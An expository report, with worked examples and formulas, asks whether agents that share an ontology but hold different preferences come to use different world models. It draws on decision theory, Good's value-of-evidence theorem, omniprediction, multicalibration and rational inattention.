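# Do agents with different preferences choose different world models when they share an ontology?

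## The question and its terms

An agent is anything that acts to reach a goal, such as a person, an animal or a chess program. To act well, it needs a way to predict the results of its actions and a ranking of the possible results. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, usually represents an agent's beliefs about the world separately from its preferences, and an agent can in principle combine any beliefs with any preferences. Two agents with the same evidence and opposite preferences could therefore agree about every fact and still act differently.

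Agents with finite memory and time may not be able to keep the two apart so cleanly. A commenter in an online discussion about AI goals argued that they can't. Predicting the future in full detail takes too long, and a finished computation is worth much more than an unfinished one, so a sensible agent settles for a model that leaves things out. Any such model makes mistakes, and how bad a mistake is depends on what the agent wants. An agent that picks its model by expected value is therefore choosing partly by its preferences. The commenter concluded that agents with different preferences will pick different methods of predicting, even if something forces them all to use the same ontology, roughly the same basic concepts for describing the world. The commenter conceded that the hard part was putting numbers on the value of a lossy model.

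Another participant objected that the part of a model that predicts human behaviour should be the same for everyone. Comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party to a trade gains by specialising in what it gives up least to produce, still held after relativity replaced Newtonian physics. Similarly, the participant argued, people would still fit a model of people far better than anything else in the world, whatever the underlying physics. The first commenter accepted this for any agent that specifically needs to predict people, but replied that in a model built to predict the number of paperclips, the part that most resembles a human decision need not be a useful model of human decisions.

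The two arguments address slightly different questions. Comparative advantage shows that a high-level model can stay valid when the physics beneath it changes, but this is little evidence about whether an agent with no interest in trade would learn that model. The rejoinder works best if people have little effect on paperclips, but they have a large effect while they own the wire and can switch the machine off. The post *models as definitions* predicts that a superintelligent AI will form a good definition of "human" for this reason, since it will need to control humans to get what it wants. How good the paperclip counter's model of people becomes seems to depend on how much people affect paperclips and how much accuracy the job requires.

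### World model, ontology, utility function, policy

Suppose two agents, a violinist and a gardener, read the same weather station. Both describe tomorrow with the same variables: rain at eight in the morning, wind speed, the overnight low, whether the violin gets wet, and whether the tomatoes survive. Their ontology is this list of variables and the values each can take. An agent's world model is what it uses to predict what will happen, especially what follows from an action, such as leaving the tomatoes uncovered on a clear night. A utility function represents what an agent wants by assigning a number to each outcome. The violinist's might assign minus ten to a soaked violin and zero to dead tomatoes. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, such as "cover the plants whenever the forecast is below two degrees".

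Writers use these words loosely. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* defines an ontology as a way of dividing a domain into higher-level concepts that are compact enough to save computation and good enough to support accurate models. Examples are atoms, molecules and reactions in chemistry, and agents, resources and trades in economics. An ontology that meets this definition has some predictive merit, but it doesn't determine a particular prediction, so two economists can share all the same concepts and still disagree about next year's prices.

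The separation is exact in a small mathematical example from De Blanc (2011), *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, where an agent's environment has a finite set of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation. With *n* states, *m* actions and *s* observations, the environment is described by *m* tables of size *n* × *n*, one for each action, and one table of size *s* × *n*. The first *m* tables give the probability of moving from any state to any other, and the last gives the probability of each observation in each state. The utility function *U* assigns a number to every state.

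De Blanc uses "model" and "ontology" as synonyms. In this report, the ontology is the lists of states, actions and observations, and the world model is the probabilities in the tables. Two agents can share an ontology but have different world models. They can also share both and differ only in their utility function *U*, since the tables contain no utilities.

AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, has the same two parts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as holding a probability distribution over all computable environments and choosing actions that lead to high expected reward under that distribution. AIXI may also explore, because information can raise its future reward. Reward therefore influences what evidence AIXI gathers, but not how likely it considers each environment given that evidence.

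Preferences and world models are treated as independent in other fields as well as in AI. In an essay on Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists, the writer complains that AI has followed operations research, statistics and economics in taking the utility function as supplied from outside. The writer's concern is that machines with bad goals escape blame for them. But a goal supplied from outside, after the modelling is done, can't have influenced the modelling, so the convention implicitly assumes that preferences don't affect which world model an agent chooses.

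Some reject the separation between preferences and world models. *The Sun is Good* (2025), an essay from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, defines a world model as a particular subject's claim about what deserves attention, and denies that there is any ground truth for models to approximate. On that definition alone, every model would contain preferences, and there would be little left to investigate. But the essay also allows that models can be wrong and that observations can count against them, so the question can still be investigated. If the gardener expects frost and the violinist doesn't, the thermometer reading will support one expectation over the other, whatever drew their attention to the temperature.

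### When the ontology itself changes

Much of the literature on goals and ontologies deals with a related problem, in which an agent defines its goal in one vocabulary and then learns that it needs another to describe the world.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places, and its utility function is not defined for a five-place world. De Blanc uses a translation φ from new states to old ones, so that the agent values each new state by the old states it maps to. He chooses φ and a translation in the opposite direction so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible and both predict similar observations. The best of ten runs of a simple search mapped each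 end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, and split the middle place almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the two old inner places. With the agent's original utility function, this mapping gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other place a utility of 0, as one would hope. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it becomes impractical for large ontologies.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a harder case. An agent is meant to turn as much matter as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, so they let it consider only universes in which atoms are basic. In our universe, carbon atoms have parts. An agent with common sense would decide that "carbon" had always meant "nucleus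 with six protons" and keep making diamond. This agent can't, because none of the hypotheses it can consider contain protons. Its simplest remaining explanation for the results of quantum experiments is that a gigantic computer, built from basic atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent might then try to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer, though its actual behavior is hard to predict.

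In both cases one agent keeps its preferences while its concepts change. In the question about the violinist and the gardener, the concepts stay fixed while the preferences differ, and we want to know whether the predictions differ too. A solution to one problem may not help with the other. For instance, De Blanc builds φ entirely from the structure of the two models, so an agent that wanted the left end would get the same translation.

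The two problems are harder to separate than these examples suggest. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Armstrong places full changes of ontology and the smallest changes of category on one continuum. A gardener who stops distinguishing light wind from strong wind has arguably changed vocabulary a little. A workable test is whether each agent could state the other's predictions in its own terms if asked. The gardener can still understand a forecast of strong wind, so the two neighbours share an ontology even though one of them ignores part of it. Whether AI systems will share our ontology is also disputed. *Preamble* sets out the pessimistic position that their internal ontologies become more alien as the systems become more powerful.

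### What can differ when the ontology is fixed

"Different world models" can mean several things, and an argument for one is easily taken for an argument for another.

The most obvious difference is in the probabilities they assign. The gardener puts the chance of frost at 30 per cent, and the violinist puts it at 10 per cent.

Agents can also differ in the distinctions they track without necessarily disagreeing. The violinist may treat all temperatures above freezing alike, while the gardener never thinks about wind. In *Benito’s Shortform Feed*, Benito wants a short way to say that he is tracking a hypothesis, without implying that he gives it even a one per cent chance. A bounded agent can track only a handful of hypotheses, and he has chosen this one. Someone else might give it the same small probability but not track it.

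In the corridor, an agent's goal affects whether it has any use for observations. An agent that wants to be at the right end can always step right, whatever it sees, because stepping into the end wall leaves it where it is. Suppose a second agent in the same four places wants to spend as much time as possible in the second place from the left. It has to step every time, so it can be there at most every other step. To achieve that, it must at least tell the left end from everywhere else, so that it can step right at the left end and left otherwise. Both agents may still have identical, correct tables in memory.

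Arbital describes a limited agent as having something like a multi-level map. The agent thinks about an aeroplane's wings when doing aerodynamics, although it knows in principle that the wings are made of atoms. It thinks about atoms when doing chemistry and about nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. If the shared ontology contains all these levels, then choosing a model includes choosing a level, and an aircraft designer and a chemist will mostly work at different ones.

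Agents can also differ in how they compute their predictions. The gardener may use a rule of thumb that clear, still nights bring frost, while the violinist checks a weather service's forecast. On most nights they may give the same answer. Read literally, the commenter's claim was about methods of predicting, so it could be true of two agents whose predictions never differed in any situation they met. That would be a much weaker result than it sounds, because the difference in method would show only on an unusual night or when one of them had to answer quickly.

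Behaviour alone does not show whether two agents share a world model. Suppose both neighbours put the chance of rain at 0.3, and each loses 1 unit by carrying an umbrella. Getting wet loses the violinist 10 units and the gardener 2. Without an umbrella, the violinist expects to lose 3 units and so takes one, while the gardener expects to lose 0.6 and leaves it at home. They act differently on the same model. If the gardener's estimate rises to 0.8, the gardener's expected loss becomes 1.6, and both carry umbrellas despite holding different beliefs about the rain.

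In general, an observer can't tell a difference in belief from a difference in desire just by watching agents choose actions under uncertainty about things they can't influence, such as the weather. Suppose an agent picks the action *a* with the highest sum of *p(s)* × *u(a, s)* over all such states *s*. If we double *p(s)* for one state, halve the utility of every action in that state, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one, the ranking of the actions stays the same. In Arbital's extreme example, an agent that assigns zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in such universes but doesn't care what happens in them. Honest forecasts help to separate belief from desire, as do bets whose prize is worth the same to the agent whatever happens. With an artificial agent, an observer can also examine its internals, or give it a new goal and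 see which of its predictions stay the same.

### How preferences could reach the model

When the ontology is fixed, preferences might shape a world model in four ways. The first is limited capacity, where the agent cannot track everything and so keeps what matters to it. The second is imperfect fit, where no available model is fully right and preferences determine which errors are tolerable. The third is different data, where agents who want different things act differently and so observe different things. The fourth is wishful belief, where the agent holds a model because it is pleasant or convenient to believe.

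The commenter's argument covers limited capacity and imperfect fit. It doesn't assume irrationality, since it is rational for an agent to use limited computation where errors have serious consequences. Wishful belief is different because the agent gives up accuracy even where it could have been accurate without any sacrifice. Different data can lead agents to different models even if they have enough memory and reason well. For example, a gardener who is outdoors at dawn all spring will learn things about frost that the violinist, who is asleep at that hour, won't.

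An agent's design can block some of the ways its preferences might affect its world model and leave others open. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* describes an AI in which planning and reward drive the system as a whole, while the world model learns only from its own prediction errors. Its author thinks that much of the human neocortex outside the frontal lobe works roughly like this. Training in such a system doesn't reward the world model for pleasant falsehoods, so there is no obvious way for it to produce wishful beliefs. A small world model would still have to leave things out, but what it left out would depend on how much each thing contributed to prediction error, which may have little to do with what the agent wants. Preferences can still affect the world model through its data, because the planner decides where the agent goes and therefore what the world model learns from.

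How much each way matters in practice is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. Theorems can establish what an ideal reasoner with unlimited memory would do, and how limits on memory and computation change that. The evidence about actual agents comes from experiments with trained planning systems and with people, simulations in which perception evolves, and measurements on language models.

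## Theory: when one set of predictions serves every preference

For a reasoner with unlimited memory and time, the standard theory of rational choice gives preferences no role in prediction. Its classic statement is the decision theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, summarises. A state is a way the world might be that the agent can't control, such as a frost tonight. An outcome is something the agent ultimately cares about, such as living tomatoes, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among a rich enough set of acts obey certain rules of coherence, the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility,

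EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a(s)),

for some probability function P and utility function U. Only one P will do. U can vary only in its zero point and its unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a temperature scale.

When the agent learns something, P changes and U stays as it was. The change follows Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

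Bayes' rule does not include utilities. Suppose two neighbours start with a probability of 0.3 for frost, and both believe that the thermometer reads low at dusk before 80 per cent of frosty nights and 20 per cent of other nights. After a low reading, both assign frost a probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, even though only one of them grows tomatoes.

The shared starting point matters because Savage's rules require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another but allow almost any initial P. An agent can obey every rule and still start out 99 per cent sure of whatever it would most like to be true. The theory therefore shows that preferences need not affect predictions and that Bayesian learning doesn't introduce such an effect, but it leaves open whether preferences influenced the prior.

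### Free information

Agents with the same prior could still form different world models if they wanted different evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" that an agent of Savage's kind never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less is also correct relative to its evidence. According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey had already proved much the same thing in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument about repeated bets in 1931.

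The proof is short. Let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act Aⱼ if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. An agent that acts at once picks the best act for its present probabilities and expects

V₀ = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Alternatively, the agent can first see the result Eₖ of a free experiment and then pick the best act for its updated probabilities. Before it knows the result, it expects

V₁ = Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ.

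By Bayes' rule, P(Eₖ) P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) equals P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ), so

V₁ = Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Under any one hypothesis the probabilities of the possible results add up to one, which lets us write V₀ in nearly the same way:

V₀ = maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

In V₁ the agent chooses an act separately for each result, while in V₀ it must choose one act for all of them. The agent in V₁ could still choose the same act every time, so V₁ is at least as large as V₀. The two are equal only if one act is best for every result.

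Suppose that the gardener loses 2 units by covering the plants and 10 if frost kills them. With a 30 per cent chance of frost, the gardener would lose 3 units on average by leaving them uncovered, so without a reading the gardener covers them every night and loses 2. A gardener who reads the thermometer covers them only after a low reading, which comes on 38 per cent of evenings. After a high reading, the chance of frost is just under 10 per cent, and the gardener leaves them uncovered. The average loss falls to 1.36 units, so the reading is worth 0.64 units.

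To the violinist, who has no use for a frost forecast, the reading is worth nothing. Good's theorem guarantees only that its value is never negative. The violinist can look or not with equal reason, and a violinist who doesn't look will end the evening with a different probability of frost from the gardener's. If a glance at the thermometer costs even 0.1 units, only the gardener should look. (The theorem also compares evidence only with no evidence. Blackwell's theorem covers the harder question of when one source of evidence is better than another for every utility function.)

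The proof needs several assumptions besides the absence of cost. Looking must not change the events on which the acts depend, as it would if the gardener had to open the greenhouse and let in the cold to read the thermometer. The agent must expect to update by Bayes' rule and then to maximise expected utility. The utility uᵢⱼ must depend only on the act and the true hypothesis, so a belief can't be pleasant or painful in itself. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a patient who would rather not know a diagnosis or an agent who enjoys wishful belief. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" when stated without its presuppositions.

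Some of these assumptions matter more than others. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to agents whose evidence is uncertain, such as someone who reads the thermometer in poor light. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result doesn't hold under the plausible decision theories for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who puts the chance of frost somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

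### One forecast for many losses

An agent that learns from a limited sample can't know the true probabilities. In machine learning, it usually fits a predictor by minimising a loss function, which scores how bad each action is under each outcome. A loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed, so preferences enter during learning.

*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which agents with different preferences need different predictions. Suppose a quantity is 0 with probability 0.4 and is otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. An agent that minimises squared error should predict the mean, 0.54, while an agent that minimises absolute error should predict the median, about 0.83. Neither agent can work out the other's prediction from its own, but either could produce both predictions if it kept the whole distribution.

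In another of their examples, an event has probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two measured features. The points that share a given probability lie on a straight line through the origin, with a different line for each probability. An agent that can use only straight-line rules will choose its line according to whether false alarms or misses do more harm. This is a simple case of imperfect fit, since no such rule can represent the whole pattern and each agent keeps the part that matters for its losses.

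The paper's proposal is to learn a single forecast without reference to any loss, and to bring in the loss only when the agent has to act. Let *f*(x) be the forecast probability that an event *y* occurs, given features *x*. Then *f* is an omnipredictor for a family of losses and a class C of comparison rules if every loss ℓ in the family has an adjustment *k* such that

E[ℓ(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + δ,

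where δ is a small permitted shortfall. The adjustment is roughly what an agent would do if the forecast were the true probability *p*. It picks the action *t* that minimises p ℓ(1, t) + (1 − p) ℓ(0, t). In the umbrella example, where carrying one costs 1 unit and getting wet costs the violinist 10 and the gardener 2, the violinist should carry an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 0.1 and the gardener whenever it is above 0.5. Both can use the same forecast, and neither has to look at the weather data again.

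The true probabilities satisfy this definition for every loss and every comparison class, but in general no method can learn them from samples. Gopalan and colleagues found that a much weaker property is enough for a large family of losses. Call a forecaster calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days given a forecast of 0.3, and similarly for every other value:

E[y | f(x) = v] = v.

Calibration alone is a low standard. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day. Multicalibration, which comes from research on fairness, also requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups, such as coastal towns or the days after a storm. Gopalan and colleagues use a version in which the forecaster sorts the inputs into cells and predicts the average outcome in each.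 The forecast is multicalibrated to within α if, for every rule *c* in the comparison class, the absolute covariance within a cell between the rule's output *c(x)* and the outcome *y* is at most α when averaged over the cells. Roughly, once an agent knows the forecast, it can learn little more about the outcome from any rule in the class.

The guarantee covers losses that are convex in the action, meaning that an average of two actions never does worse than the average of their losses. If such a loss changes by at most *B* for each unit of change in the action, a multicalibrated forecast is an omnipredictor with a shortfall of at most 2αB. (Some losses, such as the exponential loss, add a small extra term.)

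Suppose that within one cell, we replace a rival rule's action on each rainy day with its average action over rainy days, and do the same for dry days. By convexity, this cannot increase the rule's loss, and it even uses whether it rains, which a real rule couldn't know in advance. But multicalibration makes the two averages nearly equal, so the replacement does little better than a single action for the whole cell. The adjustment already picks the best single action, because the forecast equals the average outcome in the cell.

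### What the guarantee costs and where it stops

An agent can compute such a forecast efficiently if it has a method for finding rules in the comparison class that do slightly better than chance whenever a good rule exists. The amount of data needed depends on the exact guarantee. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives methods that need about 1/ε³ samples for multicalibration to within an error ε, but only about *d*/ε² for omniprediction, where *d* measures the complexity of the losses and comparison rules together. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration and four times as much for omniprediction. Both rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors, and earlier methods reached them only with partly random forecasts. Serving many preferences therefore takes less data than multicalibration, which was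 the property first used to show that it was possible.

A forecast can also be compact. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasts that compress an agent's *d* features into a few weighted sums. It compares them with linear rules of limited size, for a family of losses that includes squared error and logistic loss. For an event that either happens or doesn't, one weighted sum is enough, whereas an earlier construction used about 1/ε² components. For *K* possible outcomes, min(*d*, *K* − 1) sums are always enough and sometimes necessary. The paper doesn't give an efficient general method for finding the sums.

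*Panprediction* (2025) extends the guarantee to losses measured within overlapping subgroups, so an agent that cares only about its own valley could rely on a regional forecast. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) derives methods for events with many outcomes, and these methods are efficient whenever ordinary online learning is. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) explicitly treats the losses as belonging to different agents who act on the same forecast.

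An omnipredictor serves only the losses and comparison rules it was built for. Gopalan and colleagues show this with an example equivalent to tossing three fair coins, where the event occurs if the number of heads is even. No weighted sum of the coins is correlated with the event, so a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated for such sums. Any way of guessing from that forecast is right half the time. But the rule "predict the event if there are at least two heads" is right in six of the eight cases. An agent that can use such threshold rules, or whose loss isn't convex, has a reason to learn something the shared forecast leaves out.

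Many different forecasts can serve everyone within the family. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that if a forecast is an omnipredictor, so is any forecast that lies between it and the truth at every point. In the coin example, suppose we raise the forecast from 0.5 to 1 in exactly the four cases where the event occurs. The new forecast serves every convex loss as well as the old one, but it averages 0.75 for an event that happens half the time. Two agents holding these two forecasts would disagree on half the cases, even though each forecast is good enough for every preference in the family.

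Casacuberta and colleagues also show that this is ruled out if a forecast must correctly predict how much an agent will gain by using it instead of each comparison rule. Under mild conditions, such a forecast has to satisfy a form of calibration and be right on average across each rule. Weaker properties are enough for agents that only need to act well.

The largest gap for the violinist and the gardener is that all the losses in the family must concern the same event. An omnipredictor for rain serves any preference about rain within its family, but it may not help with frost. The neighbours could forecast rain and frost together as one event with four outcomes. But each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of outcomes, *K*. For general features and *K* above three, Bateni and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples that grows as 1/ε to the power *K* − 1. They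 leave open whether fewer samples would suffice. An agent with limited data or memory will have to choose which events to forecast, and its preferences are an obvious basis for that choice.

### Different data

The omniprediction results also assume that the agents learn from the same kind of sample and that their actions don't affect what they see. Agents that gather their own data may violate both assumptions.

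Suppose there are two doors. The left one sometimes pays out violin strings, and the right one sometimes pays out seeds. The violinist and the gardener both start with a uniform prior, which treats every payment rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and they treat the doors as unrelated. With this prior, an agent that has seen *s* payments in *n* attempts should expect the next attempt to pay with probability

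(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The violinist opens the left door ten times and is paid eight times, so the violinist's estimate is 9/12, or 0.75, for the left door and still 0.5 for the right. The gardener opens only the right door, is also paid eight times in ten, and so estimates 0.5 for the left door and 0.75 for the right. They now have different world models in the same ontology, though neither has made a mistake or engaged in wishful thinking.

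If the gardener and the violinist share their results, their predictions no longer differ. Each then has a record of eight payments in ten attempts for each door, and both estimate a 0.75 chance of payment from either one. The order of the data and the motive for collecting it don't matter, so long as each agent chose doors based only on its preferences and past results, and reports every attempt. If the gardener reported only the eight successes, the violinist would estimate 0.9 for the right door.

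Without an exchange, the gap can last indefinitely. The violinist has no use for seeds, so information about the right door has no value, and every test of that door takes away a turn at the left one. Good's theorem doesn't apply because this information isn't free. More time and memory wouldn't close the gap, since the violinist has already reasoned perfectly from all the available information.

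The violinist's estimate of 0.5 for the right door reflects ignorance, not a confident rejection of the gardener's estimate. The violinist's uncertainty about the underlying rate has a standard deviation of about 0.29 for the right door, against 0.12 for the left. Comparing two agents' estimates without their uncertainties can therefore make different data look like a deep disagreement.

Agents with the same preferences can also collect different data. Suppose a second violinist finds that both doors can give strings, and tries each once. If the left door gives strings and the right doesn't, the estimated chances of getting strings become 2/3 and 1/3, and the violinist may choose only the left door from then on. Another violinist with the same preferences but the opposite results may choose only the right.

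### Choices that fit more than one set of beliefs

So far we have assumed that an agent has a definite P. Savage derived P from the agent's choices and claimed that only one P fits them. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this is true only if an outcome is worth the same in every state, which Savage's axioms don't imply.

Suppose the gardener is indifferent between winning £7 if there is a frost and winning £3 if there isn't. If a pound is always worth the same to the gardener, they must put the chance of frost at 0.3, since 0.3 × 7 equals 0.7 × 3. But if money is worth only three-sevenths as much to them after a frost, perhaps because the nursery closes, the same indifference fits a probability of 0.5. The higher probability offsets the lower utility, just as doubling a state's probability offsets halving its utilities. Each state's utilities can be multiplied by any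 positive weight and offset in this way, so infinitely many versions of P are consistent with the same choices.

One reply is to add assumptions that make P unique again. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* does so only for states in which the agent values some prizes more than others. If the agent values every prize equally in a state, its choices don't reveal how likely it thinks that state is. Agents with different preferences may be indifferent in different states, so their choices may reveal their beliefs about different parts of the world.

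Another option is not to separate probability from utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers an AI assistant that learns what a person wants from the person's choices. The paper doesn't assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state, so the assistant learns one function that scores whole acts. If the person's choices happen to satisfy that assumption, the function can be split into a probability and a utility. Otherwise, the assistant may predict the choices well without having a separate estimate of what the person believes.

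This ambiguity limits what an observer can infer from choices, but it doesn't make any agent's predictions depend on its preferences.

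## Theory: how limited memory and computation let preferences choose the model

An agent with limited memory or time has to use a model that leaves something out. The commenter who argued that preferences affect the choice of model found it hard to put a number on what such a model is worth, but decision theory offers one. Let *M* be the set of models that the agent could use, and let *a*ₘ be the action it would take if it treated model *m* as the truth. The agent should choose the *m* in *M* that maximises

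E[U(aₘ, x)] − c(m),

where *x* is the actual state of the world and *c(m)* is the cost of building and running the model, in the same units as utility. A model that finishes its calculation after the agent has to act is worth nothing by this rule, however accurate it is. For now we take the expectation with the true probabilities, although the agent doesn't know them.

If *M* contains the true probabilities and memory and computation are unlimited, the truth is an optimal choice for every utility function, as in Savage's theory. Preferences can affect which model is best when memory or computation is limited, or when *M* doesn't contain the truth (imperfect fit).

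### Floods and frosts

Suppose that each morning a valley has a 10 per cent chance of a flood and, independently, a 30 per cent chance of frost. Perfect forecasts of flood and frost cost 5 units each per morning. A dyke keeper loses 100 units if a flood comes while the gate is open, and pays 20 to close the gate. A grower loses 50 units if frost gets into an unheated greenhouse, and pays 10 to heat it.

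Without a forecast, the keeper does best to leave the gate open every morning, which loses 10 units on average. Closing it every morning would lose 20. With the flood forecast, the keeper closes the gate on one morning in ten and loses 2 units on average, so the forecast is worth 8. Without a forecast, the grower does best to heat every morning, which loses 10 units, because never heating would lose 15 on average. The frost forecast reduces the grower's average loss to 3 units, so it is worth 7. The average losses, before paying for any forecast, are as follows.

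| Forecasts used | Keeper | Grower | Someone with both stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Flood only | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Frost only | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The keeper and the grower each buy only their own forecast, so they assign different probabilities. On a morning with a flood and no frost, the keeper is certain of the flood and puts the chance of frost at 30 per cent. The grower is certain that there is no frost and puts the chance of a flood at 10 per cent. Both are calibrated, and they would agree if they exchanged forecasts. They differ in their information structure, the rule that sorts the states of the world into signals an agent can tell apart. The keeper sorts the valley's four kinds of morning by whether there is a flood, and the grower sorts them by whether there is frost.

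Someone with both stakes would buy both forecasts at this price. With room for only one, that person should keep the flood forecast, which leaves an average loss of 12 instead of 13. Yet the frost forecast carries more information in the standard sense. Entropy, the measure that Claude Shannon introduced, puts the uncertainty about an event with probability *p* at

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

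bits. This comes to 0.88 bits for frost but only 0.47 for floods, since someone who always guesses "no flood" is right nine times in ten. A world model that learned only from its own prediction errors, scored in bits, would keep the frost forecast and let the flood forecast go.

The size of the stakes matters too. If a flood cost the keeper only 60 units, the forecast would save 4 units a morning, and the keeper would do better without it.

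### Rational inattention

Economists know a general version of this choice as rational inattention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that an agent's actions can depend on its observations only through a channel of limited capacity, as if the observations had to come down a slow telephone line. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, stressed that such an agent chooses the nature of its uncertainty as well as the amount. Let *y* be the agent's action and I(y; x) the mutual information between action and state, which is the average number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The agent then maximises

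E[U(y, x)] subject to I(y; x) ≤ κ,

where κ is its capacity. It does this by choosing how its actions will vary with the state, while the prior probabilities of the states stay fixed.

Most later work replaces the limit with a price λ for each unit of information, according to a review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), also called *Rational Inattention*. The agent maximises

E[U(y, x)] − λ I(y; x).

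This is the same selection rule, with an information structure as the model and λI as its cost. The agent chooses the structure before any signal arrives, as in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026), which applies the theory to individual choices. In a one-off decision, a capacity limit acts like a price. For the person with both stakes in the valley, a limit of one forecast has the same effect as a price between 7 and 8 units per forecast.

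Sims's agent can also choose imperfect information, such as a quick look at the river. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the solution. In state *x*, the agent takes action *y* with a probability proportional to p(y) e^(U(y, x)/λ), where p(y) is how often it takes that action overall. Combining this with Bayes' rule gives, for any two actions *y* and *z* that the agent sometimes takes,

P(x | y) / P(x | z) = e^((U(y, x) − U(z, x))/λ).

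Here P(x | y) is the agent's probability for state *x* when it chooses *y*. The agent's utilities affect these probabilities by determining which signals it acquires, even though Bayes' rule itself contains no utilities.

Suppose that information about the river costs the keeper 20 units per bit. Closing the gate is 80 units better than leaving it open in a flood, and 20 units worse at other times. For flood and no flood alike, we compare the keeper's probability when closing the gate with the probability when leaving it open. At this price, the ratio of the first to the second doubles for every 20 units in favour of closing and halves for every 20 units against. The keeper's probability of a flood must therefore be 16 times as high when closing the gate as when leaving it open, and the probability of no flood must be half as high. Both conditions hold only if the keeper's probability of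 a flood is 16/31 (about 52 per cent) when closing the gate and 1/31 (about 3 per cent) when leaving it open. The keeper closes the gate on 14 per cent of mornings and leaves it open on the others.

A second keeper on the same river protects a smaller village, where a flood costs 50 units and closing the gate costs 10. Both keepers should close the gate whenever the chance of a flood is above 20 per cent, so with a free forecast they would act alike. But when information costs 20 units per bit, the second keeper learns less about the river. This keeper puts the chance of a flood at either about 36 or about 9 per cent, and closes the gate on only 4 per cent of mornings. The keepers share an ontology and a prior, and they assign different probabilities to tonight's flood only because one has more to lose.

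Low enough stakes can make an agent ignore a variable completely. Maćkowiak and colleagues work through the case of a manager who sets a price *y* when the best price is *ax*, for some market condition *x*. The manager's utility is −r(ax − y)², where *r* measures the stakes, and *x* has a normal distribution with variance σ². The best signal removes a share

ξ = max(0, 1 − λ / (2ra²σ²))

of that variance. If λ is 2 and σ² is 1, a manager for whom ra² equals 4 removes three-quarters of the variance, while one for whom it equals 1 doesn't look at all. The formula also contains σ², so agents pay more attention to whatever varies most. Two agents with different preferences may therefore both track the same volatile variable, because it is worth watching for either of them.

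Preferences affect what kind of information an agent learns, as well as how much. An agent choosing between two actions needs to know only which is better, so learning how much better wastes capacity. Someone checking a bank balance may look more closely if it is negative, because that is when fees are high. A rationally inattentive commuter would not bother to distinguish a red bus from a blue one on the same route, although a bus enthusiast might.

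In a more extreme example from Sims, people with different preferences learn different things about the same quantity. Each person is unsure how much money they have and must decide how much to spend now and how much to leave for later. If the utility of spending is logarithmic, a person with full information would spend half. With limited capacity, their beliefs about their wealth centre roughly on twice what they spend, so they are tracking the amount. If utility is instead proportional to spending and later spending counts for less, a person with full information would spend everything at once. With limited capacity, they try to match their spending to their wealth only so far as this helps them find the point where the money runs out.

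These exact results depend on using mutual information to measure the effort of learning, which isn't always realistic. For instance, people find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than to tell 10 from 90, but if the alternatives are equally likely, the answer provides one bit of information in both cases. The argument about world models relies only on the tendency to learn more about what matters more, which Maćkowiak and colleagues argue would usually persist under other reasonable measures, though the details of behaviour would change.

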